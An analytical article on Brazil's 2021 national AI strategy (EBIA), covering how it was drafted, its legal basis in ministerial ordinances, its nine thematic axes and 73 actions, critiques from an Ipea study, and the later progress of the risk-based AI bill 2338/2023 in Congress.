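# The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2021 (EBIA): structure and content

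## How the strategy was made and how the document is built

Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial, EBIA) in April 2021 and replaced the text in July. The strategy covers regulation, education, work, research, business, public services and policing. Its core is a list of 73 "strategic actions" under nine headings, which the ministry calls thematic axes (*eixos*). An investment plan for 2024 to 2028, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), built on it.

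In the July text, MCTI (2021) says the strategy's role is to guide the Brazilian state's actions to stimulate AI research, innovation and development, as well as the ethical use of AI. "Guide" is a fair word, since the document contains no budget and almost none of its actions has a target.

### From E-Digital to the public consultation

MCTI traces the EBIA back to the Brazilian Strategy for Digital Transformation (E-Digital), which the federal government approved in March 2018 and which has 100 actions for moving production and services onto digital systems. The ministry's claim that E-Digital already pointed to AI as a priority is generous. Chiarini and Silveira (2022), in *Exame comparativo das estratégias nacionais de inteligência artificial*, a study for the federal research institute Ipea, found the term AI nine times in E-Digital, never with an action, a concrete objective or a target.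 They date the first explicit federal initiative on AI to the Digital Government Strategy of 2020. The National Innovation Policy of the same year does not mention AI.

The ministry, then known as MCTIC because it also covered communications, issued Ordinance 1.122 on 19 March 2020. The ordinance made AI a priority for research, technology and innovation projects from 2020 to 2023. MCTI presents the EBIA as the outcome of that ordinance, but work on the strategy had begun in 2019, and the public consultation had closed sixteen days before the ordinance was issued. The ordinance probably added an existing project to the ministry's priorities.

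The work had three parts. In 2019 the ministry hired AI consultants through a technical cooperation project with UNESCO to study the likely social and economic effects of AI and the policies that might limit its harms and increase its benefits. Academics and researchers received a questionnaire about how well they knew AI and their views on how to attract companies that do research in Brazil, which international partnerships to seek, how to use AI in health and public security, and which ethical principles to adopt.

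The second part was benchmarking against what other governments had done. Its results appear in the July text as seven themes common to foreign strategies: research, skills, industry, ethical standards, data and infrastructure, AI in government, and AI for social welfare. Most of these are also axes of the EBIA, but social welfare is not. The EBIA adds one axis on international affairs and another on public security.

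Chiarini and Silveira traced a passage in the EBIA's introduction to a 2016 South Korean government plan, which the ministry does not credit. The passage says that data and knowledge take precedence over labour and capital. The EBIA uses this idea, which was an epigraph in the Korean plan, as a premise. They think it is a bad premise because digital services need enormous physical infrastructure, so capital is as important as ever.

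The public consultation ran on a federal online platform from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020 and drew about 1,000 contributions, which MCTI describes as a basis for the strategy. The July text has no breakdown of the contributors, no summary of their requests and no account of what changed as a result. Brazil gave less detail about its process than Chile but more than Colombia and South Korea, which gave no account of how they wrote their strategies. According to Chiarini and Silveira, the Chilean government reported 400 participants in 69 regional working groups, 1,300 in groups that citizens convened themselves and 6,600 at online meetings. It also gave the shares from universities and industry for the two kinds of working group, and then held a consultation on the draft in which 209 people commented.

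### Two ordinances

The EBIA took legal form in Ordinance 4.617 of 6 April 2021, which appeared in the official gazette on 9 April. In the ministry's bulletin of the following Monday, MCTI's *Ministro Marcos Pontes celebra 60 anos do voo de Yuri Gagarin* (2021), the minister, the astronaut Marcos Pontes, called the strategy's publication a dream come true and said the ministry was about to deliver the first four of eight planned AI centres.

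The April ordinance sets the purposes of the EBIA, assigns the ministry its tasks and contains the strategy itself in an annex, according to the ministry's slides, *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (MCTI). Ordinance 4.979 of 13 July 2021 replaced that annex. Its only other article brought the change into force on publication, on 15 July, so the April ordinance remained the strategy's legal basis. The ministry's first follow-up report, *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (MCTI, 2022), still cites the April ordinance as the legal basis and lists the ministry as responsible for monitoring and evaluating the strategy.

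An ordinance (*portaria*) is an administrative act that a minister signs, and it ranks below laws and presidential decrees. Pontes cited Article 87 of the Constitution as his authority, which lets ministers issue instructions for carrying out laws and decrees and perform acts that the president has assigned or delegated to them. An ordinance can thus direct the ministry's own staff and the bodies under it, but it cannot create new duties for companies or citizens, since that takes a law. It also cannot command other ministries, state governments, courts or Congress, or appropriate money.

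Much of what the EBIA proposes is outside the science ministry's authority. For example, it calls for considering an update to the national school curriculum, which is a matter for the education authorities, and for a law on data protection in public security, which only Congress can pass. On points like these, the ministry can only recommend that other institutions act.

### Objectives, definition and principles

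The July text has six general objectives:

- to help draw up ethical principles for responsible AI;
- to promote sustained investment in AI research and development;
- to remove barriers to AI innovation;
- to train professionals for the field;
- to stimulate Brazilian AI in an international setting;
- to promote cooperation between public bodies, private companies, industry and research centres.

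Chiarini and Silveira make two complaints about this list. The first is that the objective of removing barriers never comes up again, so readers cannot know which barriers the ministry had in mind. This is a little too harsh, because the ministry did return to the subject, though largely by promising to identify the barriers. The diagnosis chapter names scarce skilled labour, high taxes and bureaucracy as the main problems for Brazilian startups, and the axis on regulation includes an action to map legal and regulatory barriers.

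Their other complaint is that the Brazilian plan, unlike the Argentine one, has no objective concerning people's living conditions. This is true of the six objectives. The introduction does mention better quality of life and less inequality, but as hoped-for benefits of AI rather than objectives.

MCTI acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of AI and adopts the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, given objectives set by people. These systems operate with varying degrees of autonomy. The ministry also includes the OECD's description of a system's parts. Sensors collect raw data from the environment, an operational logic turns the data into outputs, and actuators use the outputs to change the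 environment. The cycle then repeats in the changed environment, and the logic can improve each time.

Chiarini and Silveira judge this definition sound. It covers present and future systems, a lay reader can follow it, and it is usable in rules on oversight and reporting. It is also very broad, including machine learning, robotics, language processing, and voice and image recognition, so an action on "AI" may concern a factory robot or a chatbot.

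The strategy's five principles also come from the OECD, whose recommendation on AI dates from May 2019. Forty-two countries had adhered to it by the time of the EBIA, among them Brazil, which was not an OECD member. The principles are:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. human-centred values and fairness;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
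5. accountability.

The chapter on method explains the first four. Transparency, for instance, means that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, that those it affects should be able to understand the result, and that those it harms should be able to contest the result. The governance axis explains accountability later in the document.

### The diagnosis

A chapter on the state of AI in Brazil and abroad precedes the axes and consists largely of rankings and totals. MCTI reported in 2021 that Brazil spent 1.27% of its gross domestic product on research and development, against an OECD average of 2.39%. Brazil ranked 66th in the Global Innovation Index of 2019 and 124th in the World Bank's ranking for ease of doing business. In 2016 it had 224 postgraduate programmes in digital technologies, about one for every million inhabitants. MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência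 Artificial* (2021), an illustrated edition from the same month, includes a chart that is not in the gazette text. It shows 26 AI startups in Brazil in 2018, against 1,393 in the United States.

Some of the figures are doubtful. MCTI reports, citing an electronics distributor's web page, that in 2019 the United States invested 224 million dollars in AI startups, China 45 million and Brazil 1 million. Two paragraphs later, it puts worldwide funding for AI startups at more than 20 billion dollars in 2018. Together, these figures imply that the two leading countries accounted for little more than one per cent of the market, which is hard to believe. The chapter also mistakenly places the University of Oxford in the United States.

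Talent receives the most attention. In the 2020 edition of the Global Talent Competitiveness Index, Brazil ranked 80th of 132 countries, down from 49th in 2014, and last among the five BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). It did poorly on attracting talent (96th) and on openness to the outside world (115th). Chiarini and Silveira found that six of the eleven components of the attraction score were average answers to a World Economic Forum opinion survey, for which the Brazilian sample was 118 executives. The openness rank relies partly on three questions from the same survey, which asked whether foreign investment brings new technology, how common foreign ownership is, and whether the country attracts talented people from abroad. The ministry reports the ranks without mentioning the survey.

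The Ipea study rated the diagnoses of five countries on four questions, using a scale of consistent, moderately consistent, slightly consistent and absent. Brazil did well on two of them, for stating the problems it meant to tackle and for having a vision of the changes it expected. The study rated Brazil moderately consistent on its analysis of the underlying problem, because the premises of the EBIA emphasize the transforming power of AI and do not set out its risks alongside its opportunities. It rated Brazil only slightly consistent (*pouco consistente*) on the use of data and indicators because, according to Chiarini and Silveira, the figures lack historical perspective, their connection with the axes and actions is unclear, and the ministry did not adopt them as measures of later progress. One of the few figures with historical perspective is the fall in the talent index since 2014.

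Argentina and Chile received the same low rating on data, and Colombia did somewhat better. Only South Korea got full marks. Its government attached an indicator to each of its nine objectives, with targets for 2022 and 2030. One was to increase the number of AI professionals trained each year from 300 to 4,000 and then to 8,000. Readers can check such figures in the target years. Brazil's 80th place in a talent index does not imply any particular action, and the EBIA sets no target rank.

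### Nine axes and 73 actions

Three of the nine axes are transversal, meaning they apply to every field. The other six are vertical, and each deals with one field of action. Each axis has several pages of discussion, with foreign examples and statistics, followed by a list of strategic actions. The July text has the following numbers of actions, and Chiarini and Silveira arrive at the same total.

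| Kind | Axis | Strategic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Transversal | Legislation, regulation and ethical use | 12 |
| Transversal | AI governance | 15 |
| Transversal | International aspects | 4 |
| Vertical | Qualifications for a digital future | 9 |
| Vertical | Workforce and training | 6 |
| Vertical | Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | 7 |
| Vertical | Application in the productive sectors | 4 |
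| Vertical | Application in the public sector | 10 |
| Vertical | Public security | 6 |
| | Total | 73 |

The strategy emphasizes rules and oversight. Regulation and governance together have 27 actions, while research and business have 11, which is perhaps surprising for a strategy from a ministry of science and innovation. These counts are a poor measure of ambition, however, because some actions are much more specific than others. Each is a short phrase that opens with a verb, and in 21 of the 73 the verb is "stimulate" (*estimular*) or "promote" (*promover*). Some of the others describe a definite product, such as an AI observatory.

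Brazil already had many digital policies in 2021. EBIA's axis on regulation describes six federal programmes, including E-Digital, a plan for the internet of things and a scheme that supports AI research projects of up to 500,000 reais, but few of the strategy's 73 actions use them. One action ties the use of AI in federal services to the Digital Government Strategy, and another would add incentives for AI to Brasil Mais, a programme for small and medium-sized companies. A research action calls for coordination among existing initiatives but does not specify who should coordinate them. The strategy does not discuss the tax incentives for information technology companies, which date back to 1991.

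A harsher criticism is that the ministry treated the strategy as a technical exercise for itself and its consultants, and left out the people who would have to carry it out. The consultation record partly answers this. Academics filled in a questionnaire, anyone could comment online for nearly twelve weeks, and in the strategy's closing chapter MCTI says that companies, research institutions, universities and various levels of government collaborated. The process was not closed, but commenting online did not commit anyone to act, and none of the 73 actions is assigned to a named body. Schools, police forces and other ministries all have work to do under the EBIA, and nothing in the July text indicates that any of them had agreed to do it.

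## Transversal axes: regulation and ethics, governance, international aspects

The axis on legislation, regulation and ethical use sets out the ministry's position in 2021, which was roughly that Brazil should not regulate AI yet. MCTI starts from three aims that the law has to balance. The law should protect people's rights, including by protecting their personal data and preventing discrimination by algorithms. It should preserve incentives to develop a technology whose potential nobody fully understands. It should also create legal certainty about liability, since several companies may contribute to one autonomous system.

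### The case for waiting

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) has two main reasons for being cautious about regulating AI. First, AI changes quickly, so rules about it are complex and soon go out of date. Second, Brazil was adopting AI only gradually, and the general data protection law (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018), which already dealt with several of the regulatory questions, had just come into force. MCTI concludes that Brazil needs to study the effects of AI in different sectors more deeply and should avoid regulation that might needlessly limit innovation, adoption or development.

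Almost anyone could accept the aim of avoiding needless limits. In practice, it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule. The axis names no study, no sector to start with and no deadline for finishing the studies, so regulation could be delayed indefinitely.

The ministry sets four conditions for any regulation that does come:

- It should develop existing legal structures.
- It should work by principles and results, which presumably means fixing what a system must achieve and leaving the method to the developer.
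- It should weigh risks against benefits, with the human individual at the centre.
- It should include an assessment of impact in context.

According to MCTI, everyone involved understands that regulation must follow such principles. Nobody can check this claim against the public consultation because the ministry did not summarise the contributions. The ministry also wants technology-neutral rules, arguing that a rule specific to AI may duplicate an existing one. This preference and the first condition weigh against a general AI law, although the other conditions would fit one quite easily.

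EBIA devotes a paragraph to copyright. Developers usually have to copy and edit material to train a model on it, so MCTI considers clear copyright rules essential and highlights the debate on a new exception for text and data mining. None of the axis's 12 actions mentions copyright, and none is devoted to liability, one of the three opening aims.

### Automated decisions under the LGPD

The ministry relies on two rights that the LGPD gives people affected by automated decisions. They can ask for a review of a decision, such as a credit score or a professional profile, that rests only on automated processing of their personal data and affects their interests. They can also ask the company for clear information about the criteria and procedures it used, though the company may withhold trade and industrial secrets. If it refuses the information, the national data protection authority (Autoridade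 Nacional de Proteção de Dados, ANPD), which the LGPD created, can audit the processing for discrimination.

If a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant can ask for a review and for the criteria used. The bank can keep its formula secret, in which case the ANPD can look for discrimination that the applicant has no means of finding. This arrangement depends on the applicant knowing that software made the decision, which MCTI treats as a precondition for using the right to review.

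The ministry's text describes a right to a review but does not specify that a person must carry it out. Congress had still not settled the question five years later. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the science and technology committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, approved a consumer bill in June 2026 that includes a right to human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination.

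MCTI considers it desirable that people can interpret automated decisions, but it thinks too much disclosure can confuse them and expose trade secrets and intellectual property. It therefore says companies should give "meaningful information" that allows people to interpret the system. This is sensible, since a rejected borrower would learn little from source code. But the text does not specify who judges whether the information is meaningful, and a company that judges this itself has an interest in giving less.

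The ministry also accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular result. For these "closed" systems, it suggests that, instead of an explanation, decisions should be traceable through records, the system should be auditable, and there should be openness about what it can do. These measures are more useful to an auditor than to the person who received the decision.

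### The border and the shop

MCTI uses two examples of face recognition errors to show when a person needs to intervene. In the first, the system misidentifies a traveller when an airline is checking boarding passes or a customs officer is deciding who may enter the country. The ministry considers human intervention critical in this case, because the error restricts the traveller's freedom of movement and only a person can correct it adequately. In the second, a smart screen in a shop misjudges a young professional's age and shows an advertisement meant for pensioners. The ministry sees no need for immediate intervention there, and possibly no need for any.

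The technology is much the same at the border and in the shop, so the important difference is the harm a wrong result does. This is a good argument against a single rule for all face recognition, but it helps less with the cases in between. The ministry mentions personalised feeds and content moderation on social networks as everyday uses that can affect people significantly, but does not say whether wrongly deleting a post is more like an error at the border or one in the shop.

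The border example also concerns repair after an error, which requires someone to notice the error first. This is easy for a traveller at a gate but much harder for a person who never sees a job advertisement because an algorithm withheld it. The ministry cautiously concludes that where an assessment finds a high risk to individuals, human intervention "can be" an important way to reduce it, for companies and public bodies to consider.

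### The 12 actions on regulation and ethics

Under the first axis, the government should fund research on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI and encourage partnerships with corporations looking for commercial solutions in the same area. It should also develop techniques for identifying and treating the risk of algorithmic bias, and write a quality-control policy for training data. MCTI holds that AI must not create or reinforce prejudice that affects people unfairly, and lists characteristics such as race, gender, income, disability and political leaning. None of these actions includes a test for deciding when a system has done so.

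The action on procurement is the most concrete. Under it, public tenders should require solutions compatible with ethical AI. The ministry gives the example of requiring face recognition systems bought by public bodies to have a false-positive percentage below a certain threshold, which the text does not specify. A false positive is a match between two faces that belong to different people. At a rate of one in a thousand, a camera that checks 100,000 people who are not on a watch list raises about 100 false alarms. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more of the people it is looking for. A limit on false positives is therefore of little use unless the buyer also specifies the miss rate and the number of people the system will scan.

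This action is somewhat at odds with the preference for technology-neutral rules, though a requirement set by a buyer differs from a rule for the whole market. The ministry is more willing to bind the state than companies. It suggests that ethical principles could become binding requirements in every government AI initiative, but makes no similar suggestion for private ones.

Two actions concern human involvement. One is to create parameters for human intervention where an automated decision carries a high risk of harm, which the border and shop examples lack. The other is to encourage companies and public bodies to explore review mechanisms suited to their own context. Three softer actions call for multi-sector forums to define ethical principles, for transparency about the use of AI, and for codes of conduct on collecting and using data.

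Another action is to map the legal and regulatory barriers to AI development and find the parts of Brazilian law that may need updating. Only this action, of the 12, could lead directly to a change in the law, and it starts from the obstacles developers face. No action calls for a similar map of the harms that existing law fails to cover.

The last action promotes new approaches to regulatory supervision, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision and relaxed rules for a limited time. This suits a ministry that wants to learn before it regulates, because the regulator can observe a real product at small scale. But only the body responsible for a rule can relax it, and MCTI does not specify which regulators should take part or which rules they should suspend. In the governance axis, the ministry also suggests sandboxes for using open databases in compliance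 with the LGPD, but it is unclear which rules these would relax if the LGPD has to apply in full.

### Governance and precaution

The second axis covers how organisations can put ethical principles into practice. MCTI cites Singapore's model framework for AI governance as one attempt to do this. The central idea is accountability, which the ministry describes as a set of internal arrangements. An organisation can appoint people to handle compliance, train its staff, and give employees a way to raise concerns. It can also set up an ethics committee or a data review board, with internal or external members. How much of this it needs depends on what it uses AI for.

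Accountability should follow the precautionary principle. In environmental law, where the principle is best known, it means that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. MCTI uses it more narrowly to call for an analysis that identifies high-risk applications, such as health care where lives are at stake and security monitoring of public spaces. Regulators should then intervene in proportion to the risk and limit only specific uses. The ministry also considers it a form of precaution to involve the people a product affects in its development.

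The main tool is the impact report, in which an organisation assesses the risks of a system before and during its use. The data protection impact report (*relatório de impacto de proteção de dados*, RIPD) covers the risks of using personal data, and MCTI wants the data protection authority to write guidelines on how to prepare one and when it is necessary. Depending on the sector, an organisation might also need reports on security, the environment or human rights. The ministry expects the reports to provide documentation for regulators and the public and, over time, to build up a stock of approved cases against which organisations could judge new projects. Organisations would have to share their reports to build up that stock, but the axis contains no duty to publish them.

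The restraint of the first axis can be reconciled with precaution by sorting applications according to risk, even though the first axis treats uncertainty as a reason to hold off and precaution treats it as a reason to act. Regulators would then leave low-risk applications such as the shop screen alone and act early on high-risk ones such as surveillance of public spaces. The ministry probably had something like this in mind, since it rejects only needless limits in the first axis and asks only for proportionate ones in the second.

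The reconciliation depends on somebody doing the sorting, however, and none of the governance actions calls for a list of high-risk uses. The 15 actions fall into four groups:

| Subject | What the actions call for |
|---|---|
| Conduct of organisations (5) | Governance structures in the public and private sectors; voluntary, consensus-based risk standards; review boards or ethics committees; accountability practices; guidelines for the RIPD |
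| Data and bias (5) | Data sharing within the LGPD; easier access to open government data; representative data sets for training and testing; better data quality; open-source code that checks data and models for discrimination |
| Knowledge (2) | An AI observatory with links to those abroad; general and sector indicators, for example for farming, finance and health |
| Society (3) | Awareness campaigns; dialogue among several sectors; a fair spread of benefits across regions and industries |

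The standards are explicitly voluntary, and most of the other actions on organisations' conduct encourage rather than require. The precautionary principle therefore appears in the discussion but hardly in the actions, where the restraint of the first axis prevails. The RIPD guidelines come closest to an exception because the LGPD gives them legal backing, but the ANPD is responsible for writing them and can do so without the science ministry's strategy.

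The data actions have more to build on, since MCTI could cite an existing federal open data portal and catalogue of public software. The text numbers the open data decree incorrectly as 8.771 in the first axis and correctly as 8.777 in the second.

An AI observatory would collect and publish information about the development and use of AI in Brazil. It is uncertain whether the strategy led to one. Work on the indicators would be a natural task for an observatory, but the ministry does not connect the two.

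### International aspects

The third axis, international aspects, is the shortest. MCTI wants Brazil to be "proactive" in the OECD, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's economic commission for Latin America, the BRICS group, IBSA (India, Brazil and South Africa) and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The ministry does not rank these forums or say what Brazil should seek in each. It did take the strategy to at least one of them, since its slides presenting the EBIA are annexed to the record of a Mercosur science meeting in 2022.

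The ministry also wants international cooperation on technical, regulatory and legal standards, so that countries can trade in AI more easily while protecting privacy. This is awkward because Brazil has decided to hold back on its own AI rules. Its negotiators can cite the LGPD, but they would have little domestic practice on AI itself to offer as a model.

According to MCTI, Brazil has been prioritising sectors where it already has a competitive advantage, namely agriculture, livestock, mining and petrochemicals. The ministry's own startup programmes only partly match these priorities. Of the 139 startups they supported, the largest group worked in health (23%), followed by agribusiness (17.3%) and business management (8.6%).

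The axis has four actions:

- to help the Brazilian state take part in international bodies that promote the ethical use of AI;
- to promote exchanges of AI researchers in the exact sciences, the humanities and health;
- to encourage exports of AI systems by Brazilian companies, including startups;
- to develop platforms for exchanging information on AI technologies.

The export action does not mention the four strong sectors, although they would be the obvious place to start. Of the four actions, researcher exchanges are the easiest for a science ministry, because it can fund them without waiting for a regulator or a foreign government to agree.

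### From restraint to a risk-based bill

Magrani (2021), in *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial*, was an early critic of this approach, arguing that Brazil had arrived late, that its proposal for AI governance did not cover every dimension of the subject, and that this put the country at a disadvantage in a field where the European Union had taken the lead. The lateness is hard to dispute, since the ministry had numerous foreign strategies to compare. The criticism of coverage needs some qualification, because the transversal axes touch on most of the expected subjects, including bias, liability, copyright and explanation, although several of them do not appear in the action lists. The claim of disadvantage is the weakest, because a country that regulates later can also learn from the mistakes of others, as the ministry more or less hoped to do.

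Congress was already considering bills on AI. Senado Federal's *Parecer* (2024), a draft opinion for the Senate's temporary committee on AI, covers Bill 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, and several others, two of them from 2019. Bill 21/2020 would set out foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and applying AI, which is close to the principle-based regulation that the EBIA recommends. A ministry director presented the EBIA at a Chamber hearing on the bill, with the slides *Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial* (Gontijo). Although the hearing took place in July 2021, the same month as the replacement text, the EBIA's discussion of regulation mentions none of the bills.

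Researchers have since compared the strategy with the bills. In a dissertation at the University of Brasília, Oliveira Neto applied indicators of responsive and participatory regulation to five instruments: the OECD recommendation, Bill 21/2020, a 2020 resolution of the National Council of Justice, the EBIA ordinance and Bill 2338/2023. *A Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial no Paradigma do Governo Digital* (Barboza, Ferneda and Cristóvam, 2022) examines the EBIA as part of the regulation of AI in public administration. The Senado Federal undertook an evaluation of the EBIA and the later PBIA as a single national policy, partly to analyse how well they fit with Bill 2338. Such comparisons are useful, but the instruments differ in legal force, since a bill would bind companies if it passed, which the EBIA could never do.

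Bill 2338/2023 takes a different approach from the first axis. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the bill sorts AI systems into risk levels based on their impact on human life and fundamental rights, with different rules for each level. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments and an agreement between the parties.

The bill is closer to the governance axis, where the ministry had already called for intervention in proportion to risk. It would legally require what the EBIA only encourages, through a general AI law, which the ministry had hoped to avoid. On copyright, the EBIA highlights an exception that would make copying for training easier, whereas the bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

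The bill has moved slowly since. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the bill's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). In April, the Chamber appointed a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, who drafts its report. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September.

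In June 2026 Ribeiro was still writing the report, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on alignment with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). A month later Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, and the deputies had apparently not voted on it by early December.

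## Vertical axes on education, work, research and business

The first four vertical axes contain 26 actions. Research is the only one of their subjects that falls mainly within the science ministry's powers, so much of the rest is advice to schools and companies.

### Qualifications for a digital future

The education axis starts from a shortage of qualified workers. MCTI reported in 2021 that only 15% of Brazilian graduates came from the exact sciences, against about 40% in China, and blamed low interest in mathematics. It expected vacancies without qualified candidates to reach 500,000 within five years. It also said that 65% of the jobs of 2030 did not exist yet, and that almost all of those would involve technology.

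The only footnote for these figures links to an article in the business magazine *Exame*, in whose headline the head of Microsoft Brazil predicts defeat in the AI battle. Technology companies may well know their own labour market, but they also benefit when the state trains more programmers. A low share of graduates is weak evidence of low interest, since it also depends on how many places universities offer and how well schools prepare pupils for them. The talent index in the diagnosis ranks Brazil 56th for formal education but 123rd for employability, or how well people's skills match the needs of the economy. The problem looks more like a skills mismatch than a general lack of schooling.

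The ministry wants people trained in the social sciences and humanities as well as engineers. It argues that these fields will matter more as computers behave more like people, because subjects such as history, ethics and psychology teach skills needed to develop and manage AI. The corresponding action is much vaguer and only encourages "soft skills" such as creativity and critical thinking.

MCTI also finds that Brazilian schools rarely teach or assess digital literacy, which includes finding, judging and producing information with computers. Yet the 2017 national curriculum (Base Nacional Comum Curricular, BNCC) already lists the critical and ethical use of digital technology among its general competences. Schools therefore fall short of the existing curriculum, and a new one would not fix this without teachers who can teach the material.

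The nine actions are:

- to consider updating the BNCC so that it covers computational thinking and programming more clearly;
- to develop a digital literacy programme for all subjects and levels;
- to offer more undergraduate and postgraduate courses in AI;
- to encourage soft skills;
- to assess how schools could use AI while respecting children's stage of development and their data rights;
- to set up technology training for teachers;
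- to add basic data science, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics to the complementary activities of secondary schools;
- to promote exchanges of practical AI knowledge between companies and educational institutions;
- to raise pupils' interest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), with a special focus on gender and race inclusion.

The curriculum action only requires the government to consider a change. MCTI's follow-up report records a proposal to reword it so that the BNCC would offer advanced subjects in information technology, particularly AI. The original wording could have brought some programming to every pupil, but optional advanced subjects would reach only pupils who choose them, in schools able to provide them. The new wording fits the 2017 secondary-school reform, which set aside 40% of teaching time for optional content.

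Brasscom, an association of technology companies, coordinated the working group on this axis. The education ministry is not on the list of participants, although it was planning an AI course for teachers on its own online platform. The group proposed indicators for each action, such as the number of workshops or of schools with advanced subjects, but gave no starting values or targets. Counting workshops would not show whether pupils had learned anything.

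In the July text, MCTI warns unusually clearly that schools should avoid using AI to monitor children and adolescents, because they are a sensitive group. It also wants adults to listen to them about how AI affects their development. But the warning did not become an action, and the action on AI in schools does not ban monitoring. Under the action on soft skills, the working group proposed learning platforms that monitor how users' social and emotional skills develop. These platforms need not use AI, but they come close to the monitoring MCTI had warned against.

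Law 14.533 of 2023 later created a National Digital Education Policy, which gave the subject a firmer legal basis than an ordinance could. In 2025, Eleutério and Schafer's *Estratégia e Plano Brasileiros de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA e PBIA) e Educação* compared this law with the strategy and the later investment plan. It found no clear guidelines in the strategy or the plan on teacher training, teaching or curriculum principles, and judged the law's ethical and pedagogical side critical but generic.

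Some of their evidence is poor. They count three uses of the word *ética* in the EBIA, but the actions on regulation alone contain three. Their search for *formação docente* (teacher training) found nothing, but the ministry used other words for it in both its discussion and an action. Their main conclusion still mostly holds, because that action does not specify what teachers should learn, how many should take part or who should pay.

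### Workforce and training

Brazil had few AI specialists in 2021, according to MCTI, and many other workers were at risk from automation. The ministry counted 4,429 specialists in October 2019 and compared them with 415,166 information technology jobs in business, about one for every 94 jobs.

The strategy acknowledges that consolidated data are scarce, and its comparison is weak because the count comes from Lattes, the federal research council CNPq's CV database, which academics use far more than company programmers do. In the research axis, the ministry cites the same database as evidence that most Brazilian AI professionals work in universities and few in technology companies. A database of mainly academic CVs would probably give that result regardless of how many worked in companies.

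Women made up 14% of AI professionals in Brazil, according to a 2018 World Economic Forum report that MCTI cites. The ministry says Brazilian policy should take account of how race works in Brazil, but its only figures on race are American. For example, 3.7% of Google's technical staff were black, compared with 12% of the US population.

The ministry collected estimates of automation's effect on jobs from the University of Oxford, the OECD, the UN's economic commission for Latin America (CEPAL) and the federal research institute Ipea.

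| Origin | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 47% of American workers have a high chance of losing their jobs to robots | 20 years |
| OECD | 14% of jobs could disappear and another 32% change radically | 15 to 20 years |
| CEPAL | 12% of jobs in Brazil are at high risk, against a regional average of 16% | 5 years |
| Ipea | 35 million formal workers in Brazil are at risk of losing their jobs | Until 2050 |

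These numbers cover different countries and periods, and the ministry does not choose one as a basis for planning. The Ipea figure is the most relevant to Brazil but also the easiest to misread. The Ipea study estimated the probability of automation for each occupation, and a job that a machine could do may survive for decades if the machine costs more than the worker. The study also predicted new occupations in supervising, maintaining and improving the technology. Even so, it warned of high unemployment over the following 30 years if workers and the state failed to prepare.

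MCTI contrasts this with a more optimistic study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution. The study simulated the effects of AI over 15 years at adoption rates of 5%, 10% and 26%. In every simulation, low-skilled jobs decreased and higher-skilled jobs increased. Wages rose by 7% in the low-skilled jobs that remained and by 14.72% in the new skilled ones. The ministry concludes that AI will improve workers' well-being and conditions, though people will have to be prepared for it.

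This conclusion leaves out people without a job. Wages can rise for everyone still employed while unemployment also rises. The ministry's footnote links to a newspaper article with a headline about unemployment increasing by up to four percentage points, but the July text omits that figure. The text also gives only one pair of wage increases for three scenarios, so readers cannot tell which rate of adoption would produce them.

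The six actions are modest given that 35 million jobs are at risk. Under the strategy, the government should work with companies and universities to define concrete training policies, encourage employers to train their staff continuously, and strengthen lifelong learning. It should also run awareness campaigns, encourage technology specialists to stay in Brazil, and encourage diverse AI development teams. None of the actions is specifically for people whose jobs disappear, although MCTI names retraining them as a task for public policy.

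The working group shifted the focus further towards specialists. According to the follow-up report from MCTI, it proposed limiting the action on retaining talent to AI, rather than information technology as a whole, and took over the action on degree courses from the education axis. Under lifelong learning, it planned retraining for experts in data science and AI. Its participants came from training institutes, technology associations, the science ministry and the digital bank Nubank, and none came from a trade union. The word "concrete" was removed from the action on training policies.

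In December 2025, Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation of the strategy and the PBIA, found no continuous training programme for the public employees who have to carry out the policy, such as data managers and auditors of AI systems.

### Research, innovation and the AI centres

In research, MCTI could do more than advise. It reported that Brazil ranked 15th in the world for AI papers published without foreign partners and 18th for those published with them. These rankings were respectable, but Brazil was weaker in business. Companies were 26 of the world's 30 largest applicants for AI patents, while most of Brazil's AI researchers were in universities, at least according to the Lattes database of researchers' CVs.

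MCTI describes three roles for the state:

- As a funder, it can pay for new technology in public services and for private research that benefits the whole economy.
- As a flexible regulator, it can adapt its rules to fast innovation while giving investors legal certainty.
- As a steward of data, it can manage its huge databases well enough for AI developers to use them.

The research actions deal mainly with funding, and most of those on data are in the governance axis.

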